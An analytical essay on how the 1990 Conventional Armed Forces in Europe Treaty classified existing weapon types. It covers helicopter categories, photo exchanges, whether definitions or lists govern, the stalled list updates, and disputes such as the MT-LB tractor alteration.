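- A state with both attack and support versions of a type had to declare as an attack helicopter every individual machine with any of the components for guided weapons, including the aiming system and its wiring.
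- It could declare the machines without such components as combat support helicopters, or count them as attack helicopters anyway if it preferred.
- A state that had only support versions of a type on both lists could declare all of them as combat support.

A combat support helicopter could still carry guns and unguided rockets.

Each state did this sorting itself in its annual declaration, so the other parties needed a way to check it. Inspectors who found an Mi-8 declared as combat support could look inside it for the missile equipment. They could do the same with any helicopter whose type was or had ever been on the attack list, so a state could not avoid the inspection by having the name removed.

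(The Mi-24, which designers had built to attack from the start, was on the attack list only, and all but the exempt Soviet reconnaissance machines counted.)

In 1990 the Protocol listed the Gazelle only as a multi-purpose attack helicopter. French Gazelles carried anti-tank missiles, but the British Army used its own mainly for observation and liaison. Britain nevertheless declared 56 Gazelles as attack helicopters in 2014, nearly as many as its 57 Apaches, and listed another four, belonging to the Royal Air Force, under combat support. Three years later, the Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) reported that British attack helicopters had increased by 20 per cent in a year. Most of the increase came from Gazelles, which had gone from 24 to 45, so the headline figure was a misleading measure of Britain's striking power.

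### The photographs and data behind each name

A name alone does little to help an inspector identify a vehicle they have never seen. On 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty, the parties met in Vienna and exchanged photographs and technical data for the types on the lists.

For each type, the Protocol required an *exemplar*, one model chosen to represent the rest. A state photographed the exemplar from the front, from above and from one side. It had to photograph other versions only if they looked significantly different from outside, which limited the number of pictures just as the type rule limited the number of names. It labelled the side view with the technical data and the names of all the versions the picture represented.

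The annex required each photograph to be a black and white print measuring 13 by 18 centimetres. The vehicle had to contrast with the background and fill at least 80 per cent of the picture in one direction. Except for the view from above, the photographer had to stand level with the vehicle, square to its side or end. Every photograph had to include a measuring gauge painted in alternating black and white half-metre sections.

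The gauge lets anyone work out the size of the vehicle. A tank nine metres long, from muzzle to tail, that fills 80 per cent of the longer side of the print is a little over 14 centimetres long in the picture, or about a sixtieth of its real size. Each half-metre section then takes up 8 millimetres, enough to estimate the length of the hull to within perhaps ten centimetres. The bore of a 105 mm gun, on the other hand, would be only about 2 millimetres across even if the tank filled the print from edge to edge. The photographs were good for recognising a vehicle and poor for checking whether it met a calibre threshold, and for that an inspector needed the written data or a tape measure. (Inspectors could bring one.)

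Look-alikes needed an extra photograph of the interior. An M113 command post looks almost the same from outside as an M113 carrying infantry, so the photograph had to show the feature that made the vehicle a look-alike. Inspectors could compare the photograph with the actual vehicle. If their hosts declared a vehicle to be a look-alike, inspectors could have its doors or hatches opened and look inside, though the hosts could cover sensitive equipment first.

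The data were sparse. Besides the type and the name its own army used, a state had to provide only the following for each model:

| Equipment | Further data |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles | Main gun calibre and unladen weight |
| Personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and the look-alikes of both | Type and calibre of armament |
| Artillery | Calibre |
| Primary trainers | Type of armament, if any |
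| Combat aircraft, helicopters and bridge-layers | None |

The definitions in Article II use these figures, which is why combat aircraft and helicopters have none. A state did not have to disclose armour thickness, range or speed, which it might have wanted to keep secret. Nor did it have to state how many soldiers a personnel carrier held, although the category depends on carrying a squad. That hardly mattered for a carrier on the list, because the parties had already agreed how to classify it.

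Under Section IV, the Protocol is an agreement only on the existing types and the categories of data, not on the data itself. The Soviet Union could list any weight for the T-72, and the United States did not accept that weight by signing. Similarly, under Article XIII of the treaty, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office print, a state does not accept any of the information exchanged just by receiving it.

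The 22 governments sensibly agreed on types without agreeing on weights. To agree on the weight of every tank, they would have had to weigh one another's vehicles or trust one another's figures, and they had finished negotiating only days before the signing. They could agree that the T-72 was a tank without doing either. However, some entries depended on figures that no other government had endorsed. For instance, a government could dispute the weight Norway declared for its M-24s, but it had already signed a list that called the M-24 a heavy armament combat vehicle.

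## Which decided when the definition and the list disagreed

If an M-24 weighs more than 16.5 tonnes empty, it meets all the measured criteria for a battle tank, but the Protocol lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle. The classification mattered because the limit on heavy armament combat vehicles was much lower than the limit on battle tanks. No clause in the treaty gives either the definitions or the lists precedence. Article I, in the copy of the treaty on GlobalSecurity.org, a military reference site, makes every protocol "an integral part" of the treaty, so the lists cannot be dismissed as an appendix.

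On the best reading, the list decides for the types it names until the parties change it, and the definition decides for everything else. This is close to certain for weapons missing from the list. The argument is also strong for weapons on it, though there are exceptions, most clearly ambulances.

### The four possible cases

A weapon can meet a definition or fail it, and it can be on the Protocol's lists of limited types or missing from them.

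| | On the lists of limited types | Not on those lists |
|---|---|---|
| Meets an Article II definition | Counts. Example: the M-60 tank | Counts, and its owner must notify the other parties when it enters service. Example: Italy's Centauro |
| Does not meet the definition | Counts in the category that lists it, until the parties change the list. Example: a BTR-40 that cannot carry a squad | Does not count. Example: Poland's 98 mm mortar |

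(A weapon that counts can still drop out under the exceptions in Article III, for instance a tank that its owner uses only for research.)

The M-60 and the mortar are easy, because the definition and the list give the same answer.

When a weapon meets a definition but is missing from the list, the reason for the omission matters. The Centauro is missing because no army had it in 1990, and the lists in the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* are valid "as of the date of Treaty signature". Its absence therefore doesn't show that the parties thought the definition excluded it. France's VBC-90 is missing because only paramilitary forces had it. But armies already had the Soviet 100 mm antitank gun and Britain's Scimitar scout vehicle in 1990, and the parties left both out, which is good evidence that they thought the definition did not cover them. Later practice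 is consistent with this, since the Ministry of Defence's breakdown of Britain's armoured combat vehicles by type for every year from 2009 to 2016 has no line for the Scimitar, which the army was still using.

That inference holds only if the other parties knew about the weapon. If a state had hidden a type of tank in 1990, the others could not have agreed to leave it off the list, so the hidden tanks would count.

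A listed weapon can also fail the definition for either of two reasons. It may be an unusual version of a type that belongs on the list, such as a BTR-40 with anti-aircraft guns in place of its seats. Or the parties may have put a whole type in the wrong category, as they possibly did with the M-24. The State Department held that they had made no such mistake with tanks.

### The argument that the definition governs

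The counting rule in Article III applies the ceilings to all battle tanks and other weapons the treaty limits, "as defined in Article II", and does not mention the Protocol. On a plain reading, a vehicle counts if it fits the definition, whether or not the Protocol lists it.

A supporter of the list can reasonably reply that the words "as defined in Article II" could include the list as well. Only the first of Article II's three paragraphs contains definitions, but the second provides that the existing types "are listed in the Protocol on Existing Types". The parties themselves grouped the two together in the record of their first review conference in 1996, which puts the Protocol under the heading of Article II definitions, next to "combat aircraft" and "area of application".

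The reply weakens the premise but doesn't defeat it. Each definition in the first paragraph uses "means", while the second paragraph only points to a list. And even if the list is part of what Article III refers to, nothing in Article III requires a weapon type to be on the list in order to count.

Under Section IV of the Protocol, a state must notify the others when it brings into service a new type that "meets one of the definitions in Article II" or falls under a category in the Protocol. The definition therefore applies to a new weapon before anyone has listed it.

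Strictly, this proves only a duty to notify. In theory, a new weapon could be notifiable at once but not count towards the limits until the parties added it to the list. The parties cannot have meant that, because the Joint Consultative Group could add a type only by consensus. A state could have fielded 500 tanks of a new design, notified them correctly, and kept them out of the count for ever by objecting to the entry. The American assurance in the White House papers that the limits covered future weapons also did not depend on their being listed. The premise is sound for new types, but it does not apply to types already on the list.

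The treaty's procedure for changing the lists also fits the definition-first view much better. Under Article II, an update is not an amendment, so no parliament has to ratify it. The State Department classed updates among "minor matters of an administrative or technical nature". That is a fair description if an entry only records that a weapon already meets the definition. If the entry were what brought the weapon under the ceilings, adding a new type of tank would extend a state's legal obligations, which is not a minor matter. This argument is not conclusive, because governments can agree to a simplified procedure for something important.

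The last premise is the parties' decision at the 1996 conference to correct the lists. In the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), available on the Dutch government's site wetten.overheid.nl, they agreed that the corrections should include removing types, models and versions "that do not meet Treaty criteria", and they called such entries "inaccuracies". A list can be inaccurate only by some outside standard, and the obvious standard is the definitions.

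This is the best evidence that the definition is more basic than the list. But the parties thought they had to remove the wrong entries, which is evidence that the list had force too. If a type that failed the definition had never counted, a state could have ignored its entry. The natural reading is that a mistaken entry should be removed, but still counts until it is.

### The argument that the list governs

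The Protocol's tank list begins "Existing types of battle tanks are", followed by the names. The next sentence provides that all models and versions of those types "shall be deemed to be battle tanks of that type". In legal drafting, deeming something to be a tank means treating it as a tank whether or not it is one. All 22 governments signed this, so none of them could later reopen the question by weighing a vehicle.

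The word "deemed" probably carries less weight than it seems to. The full phrase is "battle tanks of that type", and its main job may be to settle that an M-60A3 is an M-60, rather than that an M-60 is a tank. The opening words of the list would then have to carry the argument, and they read as a statement of fact that the parties believed to be true. A statement of fact can turn out to be wrong. (It is not much of an objection that "deemed" is an English word in a treaty with six equally authentic languages. The Federation of American Scientists copy of the State Department's analysis records that the negotiators worked in English and conformed the other five texts to it.)

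The helicopter lists are further evidence that Article II does not override the tank list. The drafters wrote it into the rule when they wanted an individual machine's features to override its name. The sentences under both lists of attack helicopters begin "Subject to the provisions" of the helicopter protocol, which lets a state sort its Mi-8s by the equipment fitted to each one. The sentence under the tank list has no such opening, though the drafters could have added one if they had wanted Article II to override the list.

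The strongest evidence that the list overrode the definition is the treatment of disabled troop carriers such as the anti-aircraft BTR-40A. Even if the BTR-40A fits Article II's definition of a look-alike, it counts under the treaty because its name is not on the look-alike list. The drafters could have exempted look-alikes "as defined in Article II", the phrase they used in the counting rule, but they exempted only those "included in" the list.

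The American government still took this view two decades later. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) accused Russia of failing to declare look-alikes that were "accountable under" the Protocol. The complaint did not mention Article II, though official summaries seldom contain careful legal reasoning.

The remaining premise is that primary trainers and unarmed transport helicopters have a list and no definition in Article II.

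That is true, but it does not show that a name overrides a description, because the headings of those two lists describe what belongs on them. The duty to notify new types covers anything that falls under a category in the Protocol, and the department explained that the drafters added those words because of these two categories. A new trainer therefore has to fit a description just as a new tank does, though the trainer's description is in a different part of the treaty.

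In the 1980s Britain wired dozens of its Hawk trainers to carry Sidewinder air-to-air missiles in wartime, which is more armament than basic training in weapon delivery requires. The Protocol still lists the Hawk as a primary trainer, and in 2016 Britain reported 96 of them in that category, which does not count toward the ceiling on combat aircraft. But the lists of exempt equipment have no "deemed" clause, so another party could have challenged an armed Hawk more easily than an M-60.

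### Ambulances

Armies build most armoured ambulances on the hull of an ordinary troop carrier. Under Article II, such ambulances "shall not be deemed" armoured combat vehicles or look-alikes. The Protocol by itself would count an ambulance version of the American M113 as a personnel carrier, because it counts every version of the M113 as one unless the look-alike list names it, and that list has no entry for an M113 ambulance.

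Both provisions are worded as deeming clauses, but they lead to opposite results. Article II has to take precedence, because its clause deals specifically with ambulances and would be nearly useless if it covered only those on a chassis that the Protocol did not list. The parties seem to have read it this way. In 1996 they included "enhanced transparency measures" for ambulances on listed chassis among the questions that needed more work, which would have been odd if every such vehicle already had to appear in the annual count.

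The exemption was open to abuse. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Russia left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 figures by marking them as ambulances. The U.S. Department of State called the designation improper, an objection that makes sense only if a real ambulance was exempt, whatever hull it was built on.

The helicopter protocol or a specific exclusion in Article II can therefore override the list, even for the types it names. A general definition does not override the list, because the drafters wrote the list to apply that definition.

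### The American view, and how much weight it deserves

The State Department wrote in its analysis for the Senate that the Protocol "fleshes out" the definitions by clarifying which weapons in the area they capture. On this account, a tank is subject to the treaty because the definition captures it, and the list makes that clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the helicopter protocol similarly says that the negotiators drew up the helicopter lists from the Article II definitions and agreed criteria on equipment.

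But the department also held that a BTR-40 counts even if it cannot do a troop carrier's job. A vehicle with no room for a squad is not "designed and equipped" to transport one, so the list must change what counts rather than only clarify the definition. The department's commentary on Article III, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, likewise treats the lists of exempt equipment as an addition to the seven exceptions in that article.

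The two positions are consistent if the parties applied the definition once, when they agreed on the list, so that they would not have to argue about each vehicle. Similarly, if the apartment building used both its weight limit and its list of banned breeds, the limit would explain why Rottweilers were on the list, but a Rottweiler under the limit would still be banned.

All of this is the American reading, which the State Department wrote in 1991, after the signing, to persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty. The other governments did not sign this explanation, so it could not settle the matter by itself. They did not always agree with it either, as the Soviet Union showed in the dispute over its naval infantry and coastal defence weapons.

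The ordinary rules for reading treaties, in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), help a little here. The United States and France never ratified the convention, but governments generally accept these two articles as customary law. Article 31 requires readers to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to consider what the parties later agreed about the treaty and how they applied it. Article 32 allows readers to use the negotiating history as a backup, to confirm a reading or to resolve an ambiguous or absurd one.

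Under these rules, the 1996 decision deserves more weight than the State Department's analysis, because all 30 parties adopted it. The department's reports of what negotiators said are useful history, but they are one side's recollection. The treaty's purpose favours keeping listed types where they are, because a ceiling depends on an agreed count, and governments would soon disagree about the count if any of them could reclassify a vehicle by weighing it again.

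Lawyers also try to read a treaty so that every clause has an effect. If the definition always prevailed, the drafters would have had no reason to make the exemption for look-alikes depend on a list of names, and if the list always prevailed, a new tank would stay outside the ceilings until its owner agreed to add it. Every clause has an effect if the list governs the types it names and the definition governs the rest. This reading also seems to me more sensible, since people usually list examples to prevent arguments about them, not to permit everything they left out.

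### What states did, and how firm the answer is

British practice supports the rule for unlisted weapons. The Ministry of Defence described the equipment it counted "as defined in Article II", which is the wording of Article III. Its figures for January 2016 include 108 Typhoon fighters and 56 Warthog armoured vehicles, neither of which was on the 1990 lists. The parties might have added both by then, but they would have had to act unusually fast to add the Warthog before Britain began counting it. The Warthog entered service during 2011, and Britain was already counting 58 of them on 1 January 2012. The group responsible for updating the lists had not done so once in the treaty's first five years.

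The same figures offer some support for the rule on listed weapons. In 2016 Britain counted six Chieftain and Centurion tanks that it described as obsolete and non-operational, and kept as training aids, gate guardians or museum pieces. A tank at a barracks gate is hardly "capable of heavy firepower", as the definition requires, but Britain still counted it under its old name. This evidence is limited because Britain had 253 tanks against a ceiling of 1,015, so counting the six put it at no disadvantage, and a state may overcount its own forces out of caution without believing that it has to.

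A government could hardly have defended leaving a new tank out of the count on the grounds that the list did not name it. The wording of Article III, the duty to notify, the British figures and the absurd results of such an omission all count against it. The answer is nearly as firm for odd versions of listed troop carriers, because the Protocol explicitly makes their exemption depend on the list.

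The answer is least certain when a whole type is listed in the wrong category. The treaty set up no court to decide such cases, and the parties agreed to remove mistaken entries without specifying how to treat a vehicle in the meantime. The better reading is that the owner of an M-24 counts it as a heavy armament combat vehicle until the parties move it, even if it weighs 17 tonnes. A government that called it a tank would have a reasonable argument, but it would be departing from a list it had signed.

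## How new types were to be notified and added, and what happened

A new tank counted toward the ceilings as soon as it entered service in Europe, even if the Protocol did not list it. To keep the lists current, Section IV of the Protocol required each state to tell the others about its new types, and all of them to start updating the lists within 60 days. In May 1996, five and a half years after signature, the parties acknowledged that they had never updated the lists. Ten years later they still had not finished updating them.

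### What a state had to report

A state had to give notice of a new type when the equipment entered service with its armed forces inside the area of application. The United States therefore had to give notice if it based a new tank in Germany, but not if it gave the tank to a division in Texas. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the State Department's analysis, it also didn't have to give notice of new equipment that crossed Europe within the seven days allowed for transit. Equipment used only for research was not "in service", so a prototype on a test range didn't require notice.

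A state had to report

- any new type that met an Article II definition or belonged to one of the Protocol's categories, and
- any new model or version of a type already on the lists.

It had to send the technical data and photographs at the same time, to the same standard as in 1990.

The notice was meant to add missing types to the lists, so a state that bought a listed type from a neighbour had nothing to report under Section IV. For example, Poland had no new type to report when it took over Leopard 2 tanks from Germany in 2002, because the Leopard 2 had been on the list from the start. By contrast, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain all brought the Typhoon fighter into service in the 2000s, and on a plain reading each owed a notice for as long as the list omitted it.

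Section IV required states to give notice of new equipment when it arrived, so a state could introduce a new type of tank and tell the other parties the same day. By contrast, the parties agreed in 1996 to give one another at least 42 days' warning before changing the designation of a military unit. The lack of advance notice for new equipment probably did little harm, since an army can rarely keep a new tank secret until it reaches the troops.

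### Sixty days to begin

After a notice, the parties had to "initiate update actions" as soon as possible and within 60 days. They could meet that deadline by putting the new type on the agenda of the Joint Consultative Group. Section IV set no deadline for finishing the update and no consequence for failing to finish it. Article II added only that the parties should update the lists "periodically", without giving an interval.

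Even the deadline for starting fitted the Group's calendar badly. Under the protocol on the Group, which FAS reproduces, it held two regular sessions a year, each lasting up to four weeks unless the Group decided otherwise. If the sessions were evenly spaced, the gaps between them were about 22 weeks long, so the 60 days could begin and end between sessions. Any state could request an extra session, which had to open within 15 days, but that would have been a lot of trouble for one new howitzer.

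Once the Group met, any party could put any issue about the treaty on the agenda, so the others could not prevent a discussion. Decisions, however, required consensus, which Article XVI defined as "the absence of any objection by any representative of a State Party". Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*, an issue of the Dutch government's treaty series, prints this wording in the treaty with the changes agreed in 1999, which did not alter the consensus rule. Nobody had to vote for a new entry, and a delegation with no opinion could stay silent. But any one party, even Iceland, which has no army, could block the entry by objecting.

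The delegates in Vienna could update the lists on their own authority because Article II provides that updates "shall not be deemed amendments". The Protocol was an integral part of the treaty, so adding a tank to it would otherwise have been an amendment, which every party had to approve and then ratify.

The 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty needed ratification and never entered into force. Updates to the lists would probably have stalled too if each new howitzer had needed 30 ratifications.

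The parties could not blame a late start, because they applied Section IV provisionally from the day they signed, two years before the treaty entered into force. They wanted the duties to notify and update to apply in the meantime.

### What the review conferences found

The first review conference met in Vienna from 15 to 31 May 1996. Its Final Document, which Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake conventionele strijdkrachten in Europa* (1996) prints in English, recalls the duty to update the lists periodically and then states that nobody had done so "since the Treaty's conclusion". The 30 parties instructed their delegations to the Group to carry out the update. They also agreed that

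- the Group should correct any inaccuracies, and remove types, models and versions that did not meet the treaty's criteria,
- it should consider whether to update the lists every year, and
- it should consider an electronic version in all the official languages.

The parties did not identify any of the inaccuracies. An obvious candidate is the Soviet rocket launcher that seems to be listed twice, with different names and calibres.

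A yearly update would have suited the Group better than the original procedure, since it could have dealt with a year's notices in one sitting. The electronic version mattered because the lists ran to hundreds of designations in six languages, and in 1996 governments still exchanged their annual data on paper. At the same conference, they agreed to try to send a diskette as well.

Five years later the parties met again and noted that the Group had not completely carried out its instructions. They asked it to finish as soon as possible and repeated all three points from 1996. This account comes from the French text of the *Conclusions officielles de la deuxième conférence chargée d’examiner le fonctionnement du traité* (2001), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which publishes many of the treaty's documents.

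The same conclusions record almost 6,000 notifications a year, besides the annual data exchanges, and more than 3,300 inspections and observation visits since the treaty began. So the parties were able to keep one another informed. A state could send a notification by itself, whereas an entry on the lists needed all 30 governments to agree, or at least not to object.

The consensus rule cannot fully explain the delay, because between the two conferences the Group negotiated the entire 1999 adaptation agreement under the same rule, and that agreement reset every party's ceilings. A more likely reason is that the lists were never urgent. New tanks and aircraft counted anyway, and the parties were busy with more pressing matters, mainly a dispute in 1996 over how many weapons Russia could keep on the treaty's northern and southern flanks, and then adaptation for the next three years. This is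 an inference, because neither conference explained the delay.

At the time of the third conference, in 2006, NATO published a statement on behalf of the 22 allies that were parties to the treaty, but not the other eight parties, which included Russia. The allies noted that the Group had still not fully done what it was asked to do at the first two conferences, and called on it to finish before the next conference. They repeated the instruction to correct inaccuracies and the suggestion of a yearly update. They did not mention the electronic version; the Group may have produced one by then, or the allies may have stopped asking for it.

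They also raised an issue that the 1996 and 2001 texts had not mentioned, the "unilateral reinterpretation" of how to categorise and report items in the Protocol. The statement does not name the states responsible. The old lists probably had something to do with it, since a government that cannot get an entry changed has a reason to read it differently.

It is unclear how much of the update the Group had finished by 2006. "Not completely" could mean that it had agreed on most of the changes, or it could be a polite way of saying almost none. The 2001 and 2006 texts do not mention any entries that the Group had added or removed. Its proceedings were confidential unless it decided otherwise by consensus.

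### A rule that might have worked better

The 1999 adaptation agreement was the best opportunity to repair the procedure. The negotiators rewrote large parts of the treaty, including the ceilings and the counting rules, but left the system for updating the lists unchanged. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) keeps the Protocol as an integral part of the treaty and repeats the Group's duty to update it. A country that wanted to join would have had to submit the names of its own existing types, which would have made the lists longer.

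The same agreement's rules for changing a national ceiling are a better model. A state that wanted to raise its ceiling beyond a set margin needed the consent of all the other parties. It had to notify them at least 90 days in advance, and the increase would take effect on the date in the notice unless one of them objected within 60 days.

Under both rules, a single objection is enough to block a change. If nobody does anything, a change to a ceiling goes through, but a new type stays off the lists until the Group meets, discusses it and takes a decision. If the negotiators had used the ceiling rule for both, France could have notified a new tank and had it added to the list about three months later without a meeting.

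Applying this rule to everything would have carried some risk. A new entry on the look-alike list takes vehicles out of the count, so a state could have slipped in a doubtful exemption during a busy month and relied on nobody noticing. A new entry on the tank list can only add to its owner's count or leave it unchanged, so the other parties have little reason to examine it closely. Automatic approval would therefore have been safe for equipment that counts, but exemptions would still have needed a proper decision.

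### Two tanks that came after the list

The French army began to receive the Leclerc tank in the early 1990s. It has tracks, weighs more than 50 tonnes and carries a 120 mm gun in a fully rotating turret, so it meets every measured criterion for a battle tank. The only French tank listed in the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* is the AMX-30, which has a different name and hull. The Leclerc was therefore clearly a new type, and France had to notify it as one.

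Under Article II, the Leclerc counted toward France's limit of 1,306 tanks from the day it entered service. The French army eventually took about 400 Leclercs. If only listed tanks had counted, France could have filled its allowance with older models and kept the Leclercs as well, giving it almost a third more tanks than the treaty allowed.

The Russian T-90 is harder to classify, because Russia could have presented it either as a new type or as a version of the T-72, which is on the list. Its designers developed it from the T-72 and called it the T-72BU before it got its new name. Russia accepted it for service in 1992. It is plainly a battle tank, with a 125 mm gun in a rotating turret and a weight of about 46 tonnes when loaded for combat. Even without fuel, ammunition, crew and reactive armour, it weighs more than twice the 16.5-tonne threshold.

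| | T-90 as a new type | T-90 as a version of the T-72 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it counts | It meets the Article II definition | The type rule covers every version of the T-72 |
| Notice to the other parties | Required | Required |
| Technical data | Gun calibre and unladen weight | The same |
| Photographs | A full set, for a new exemplar | Only if it looked significantly different from the T-72 exemplar |
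| Change to the tank list | A new entry | None |

The first reading seems better, because the drafters usually followed the names that armies used. The T-54 and the T-55 have separate entries, although the T-55 was developed from the T-54 and the two are hard to tell apart. But the American M-60 family has one entry for several versions, and by that standard one could reasonably call the T-90 a late T-72.

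It made little difference whether the T-90 was a new type or a version of the T-72. Russia had to count and report the tank in either case, and the other parties would have received nearly the same information. The classification mainly affected whether the Group had any work to do, because if the T-90 was a version of the T-72, its absence from the tank list was not a gap.

Russia had to give notice of the T-90 only once the first one entered service west of the Urals, inside the treaty's area of application. By 1995 it reportedly had only about a hundred T-90s and kept them in its Siberian Military District, east of the Urals, so they did not count toward the ceilings.

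The published texts of the review conferences do not record when Russia sent that notice, or whether it called the tank a type or a version. Other governments' published figures are little help. The UK government's *Statistical Bulletin 4.02* (2014) gives other nations' holdings only from 2009, after Russia had stopped sending data.

### Where the old lists did matter

The outdated lists had little effect on the accuracy of the overall count. In 2006 the allies reported that the equipment inspectors counted at declared sites matched the owner's data "almost without exception". This is good evidence that the totals were right but weaker evidence that the categories were, since an inspector can find exactly the 40 vehicles a state declared and still think that ten of them belong in another category.

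Helicopters were more of a problem, because inspectors had the right to look inside one declared as combat support only if its type was, or had been, on the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters. A type that first entered service in the 2000s, such as the NH90 transport helicopter, could be on the list only if the Group had added it. If it was not listed, this rule gave inspectors no right to look inside, though the host could still let them.

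The results were oddest for troop carriers. If an army had taken the seats out of some of its old M113s in 1998 and fitted a new radar, the vehicles could no longer have carried a squad. They would still have counted as personnel carriers, because every version of the M113 did unless the look-alike list named it. The army would have had to keep counting them until all 30 parties accepted a new entry, and the Group was not producing any.

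If the same army had put the same radar into a completely new vehicle, no list would have named the hull, so the type rule would not have applied. The army could instead have gone straight to the definitions in Article II. Under those, the vehicle would have been at most a look-alike, so it would have stayed out of the count from the first day.

It is hard to see a military reason for treating the two vehicles differently. Exempting vehicles by name made sense as long as someone kept adding new names to the list. Without updates, a government that followed the list strictly could end up counting radar trucks as infantry carriers, while another might report them as look-alikes anyway and wait for an objection.

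After 2007 there was little prospect of bringing the list up to date. When Russia suspended the treaty that December, it stopped supplying all the information the treaty required, according to the U.S. Department of State. That information would have included notices of new models such as the T-72B3, an upgraded tank that Russian units began to receive a few years later. But Russia remained a party, so its delegates could still block an update in the Group.

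In 2015 Russia announced that it would stop attending the Group's meetings, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). It asked Belarus to look after its interests in the Group, so someone was still there to object to updates. Only a representative could object, so if Russia had left no one in its place, the remaining parties might in theory have updated the lists without it. Even then, a current list of Russian tanks would have been of limited use, because Russia no longer admitted inspectors.

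## How disputed models were settled

The negotiators settled the hardest arguments over particular models before the signing, mostly by writing a special rule for each one. Later disputes went from inspectors to the Joint Consultative Group, where the country that owned the disputed vehicle could block any decision. Several, mostly about Soviet-built troop carriers, were still open in 2011.

### The MT-LB, a tractor that could carry infantry

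The MT-LB is a tracked, lightly armoured Soviet vehicle with a machine gun in a small turret and space for soldiers in the back. "MT" stands for "multi-purpose tractor" in Russian. The Soviet Union's East European allies used it as a personnel carrier, and so did Soviet units in the far north, because it crosses snow and ice well. But most Soviet MT-LBs towed antitank guns, which the treaty did not limit.

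Soviet negotiators wanted to exclude the MT-LB from the treaty, so that they would neither count nor report it. The NATO states objected that it had seats for troops in the back. Both sides had a case, and Article II did not settle the dispute, because its test depends partly on what a vehicle was designed for and the MT-LB was designed for more than one job.

In the end the Soviet side offered to alter the tractors so that they could no longer carry a squad, and to count the rest. NATO accepted, and the drafters put the bargain in a footnote to the list of personnel carriers. Under the footnote in the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, an owner had to

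- remove the left-hand seats for the infantry squad, and
- weld the racks for ammunition in place, at six or more points on the floor and side.

The altered vehicle, the MT-LB-AT, had its own entry on the look-alike list, with a photograph of its interior. Owners had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to alter their vehicles. They could do this in their own workshops, but they had to destroy most surplus weapons at declared reduction sites, where other parties could watch. Any unaltered MT-LB counted as a personnel carrier.

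The Soviet Union reported 10,200 MT-LBs at signature, only 1,300 of them unaltered. The table compares the result with what each side might have had without the footnote.

| | MT-LBs counted | Share of the 20,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to one state |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet opening position | 0 | 0% |
| Every MT-LB a personnel carrier | 10,200 | 51% |
| With the footnote | 1,300 | 6.5% |

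The Soviet Union therefore kept its 8,900 tractors without counting them towards its ceiling on armoured vehicles. If they had counted, it would have had to destroy or convert 8,900 more vehicles, and destruction was expensive. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) puts the cost of Germany's reductions, the second largest after Russia's, at more than 100 million marks.

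NATO got the MT-LB onto the list, though this was less than it had wanted. Every MT-LB in Europe now counted unless its owner had altered it or it appeared on the look-alike list, and inspectors could still check the altered ones. The rule also covered the MT-LBs of the Soviet Union's allies, who actually used them to carry infantry.

The Soviet figures imply that workshops had altered 8,900 vehicles by the day of the signing, although the footnote's deadline was 1995. Many of the tractors may already have had suitable racks, or the Soviet Union may have included vehicles that it had decided to alter but had not yet altered. The other parties could find out which only by visiting the units.

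### How well a weld holds as proof

The footnote gave inspectors something to look for, but according to *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, they had to examine a look-alike's interior from outside the vehicle. A missing bench is easy to see through a back door, but six welds are harder to count, particularly if the racks are full or the host has covered them.

The footnote also meant that the parties did not have to agree on how many soldiers make a squad. They simply agreed that a vehicle altered in this way could not carry one. The standard MT-LB carries about eleven passengers, and an altered one kept its right-hand seats, so it still had room for five or six soldiers, which suited a gun crew.

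The welds were a weak physical barrier. A mechanic with a grinder could probably cut through six of them and refit a bench in a few hours, so a regiment could have had its tractors carrying infantry again within days. Welds were still better than bolts because cutting and rewelding leaves marks, while a crew could have undone bolts after each inspection and tightened them before the next without leaving a trace.

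Inspections were too infrequent to make this a strong safeguard. Once the reductions were over, the *Protocol on Inspection* required a state to accept inspections each year equal in number to 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", mainly the units and depots holding weapons limited by the treaty. At that rate, a regiment could expect a visit about every seven years on average.

The State Department nevertheless told the Senate that the alteration removed an MT-LB's capacity to carry troops as effectively as the changes made to many NATO look-alikes. That was probably true, since a NATO army could also have reversed its changes, for example by taking the radios out of an M113 command post and putting the benches back. NATO could hardly have demanded permanent alterations to Soviet vehicles without offering the same for its own.

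The footnote was tested in practice at least once. After inspections in Azerbaijan in 1999 and 2000, the United States questioned the country's figures, partly because of MT-LB tractors that Azerbaijan had not altered properly. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements and Nonproliferation Agreements*, which covers 2001, Azerbaijani officials did not dispute what an MT-LB was, and replied that the defence ministry had since altered the vehicles as the treaty required. The department found this plausible, but no inspection had confirmed the alterations.

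On a strict reading, the repair came too late, because the 40 months had run out in November 1995 and any MT-LB still unaltered then should have continued to count as a personnel carrier. The American report doesn't mention the deadline. Azerbaijan may have done the work on time but badly, or the United States may have cared more about the seats than the deadline.

### A cap and a veto for helicopters

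For one group of Soviet helicopters, the negotiators limited the number of exemptions instead of requiring an alteration. The Mi-24 was an attack helicopter, but the Soviet Union had fitted some Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks for other work, such as spotting targets for artillery or taking samples to detect chemical contamination. Under the rule described by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union

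- could leave no more than 100 of these helicopters out of the count, for both models together,
- still had to report the exempt ones and let inspectors look inside them, and
- had to count every one above 100 as an attack helicopter, however it was equipped.

Because the Mi-24R exception was capped at 100 helicopters, the other parties did not have to believe that the model was harmless. If the Soviet Union had secretly armed all 100, it would have gained the equivalent of 5 per cent of its group's ceiling of 2,000 attack helicopters. The MT-LB footnote had no cap, so the other parties had to rely much more on the alteration being genuine.

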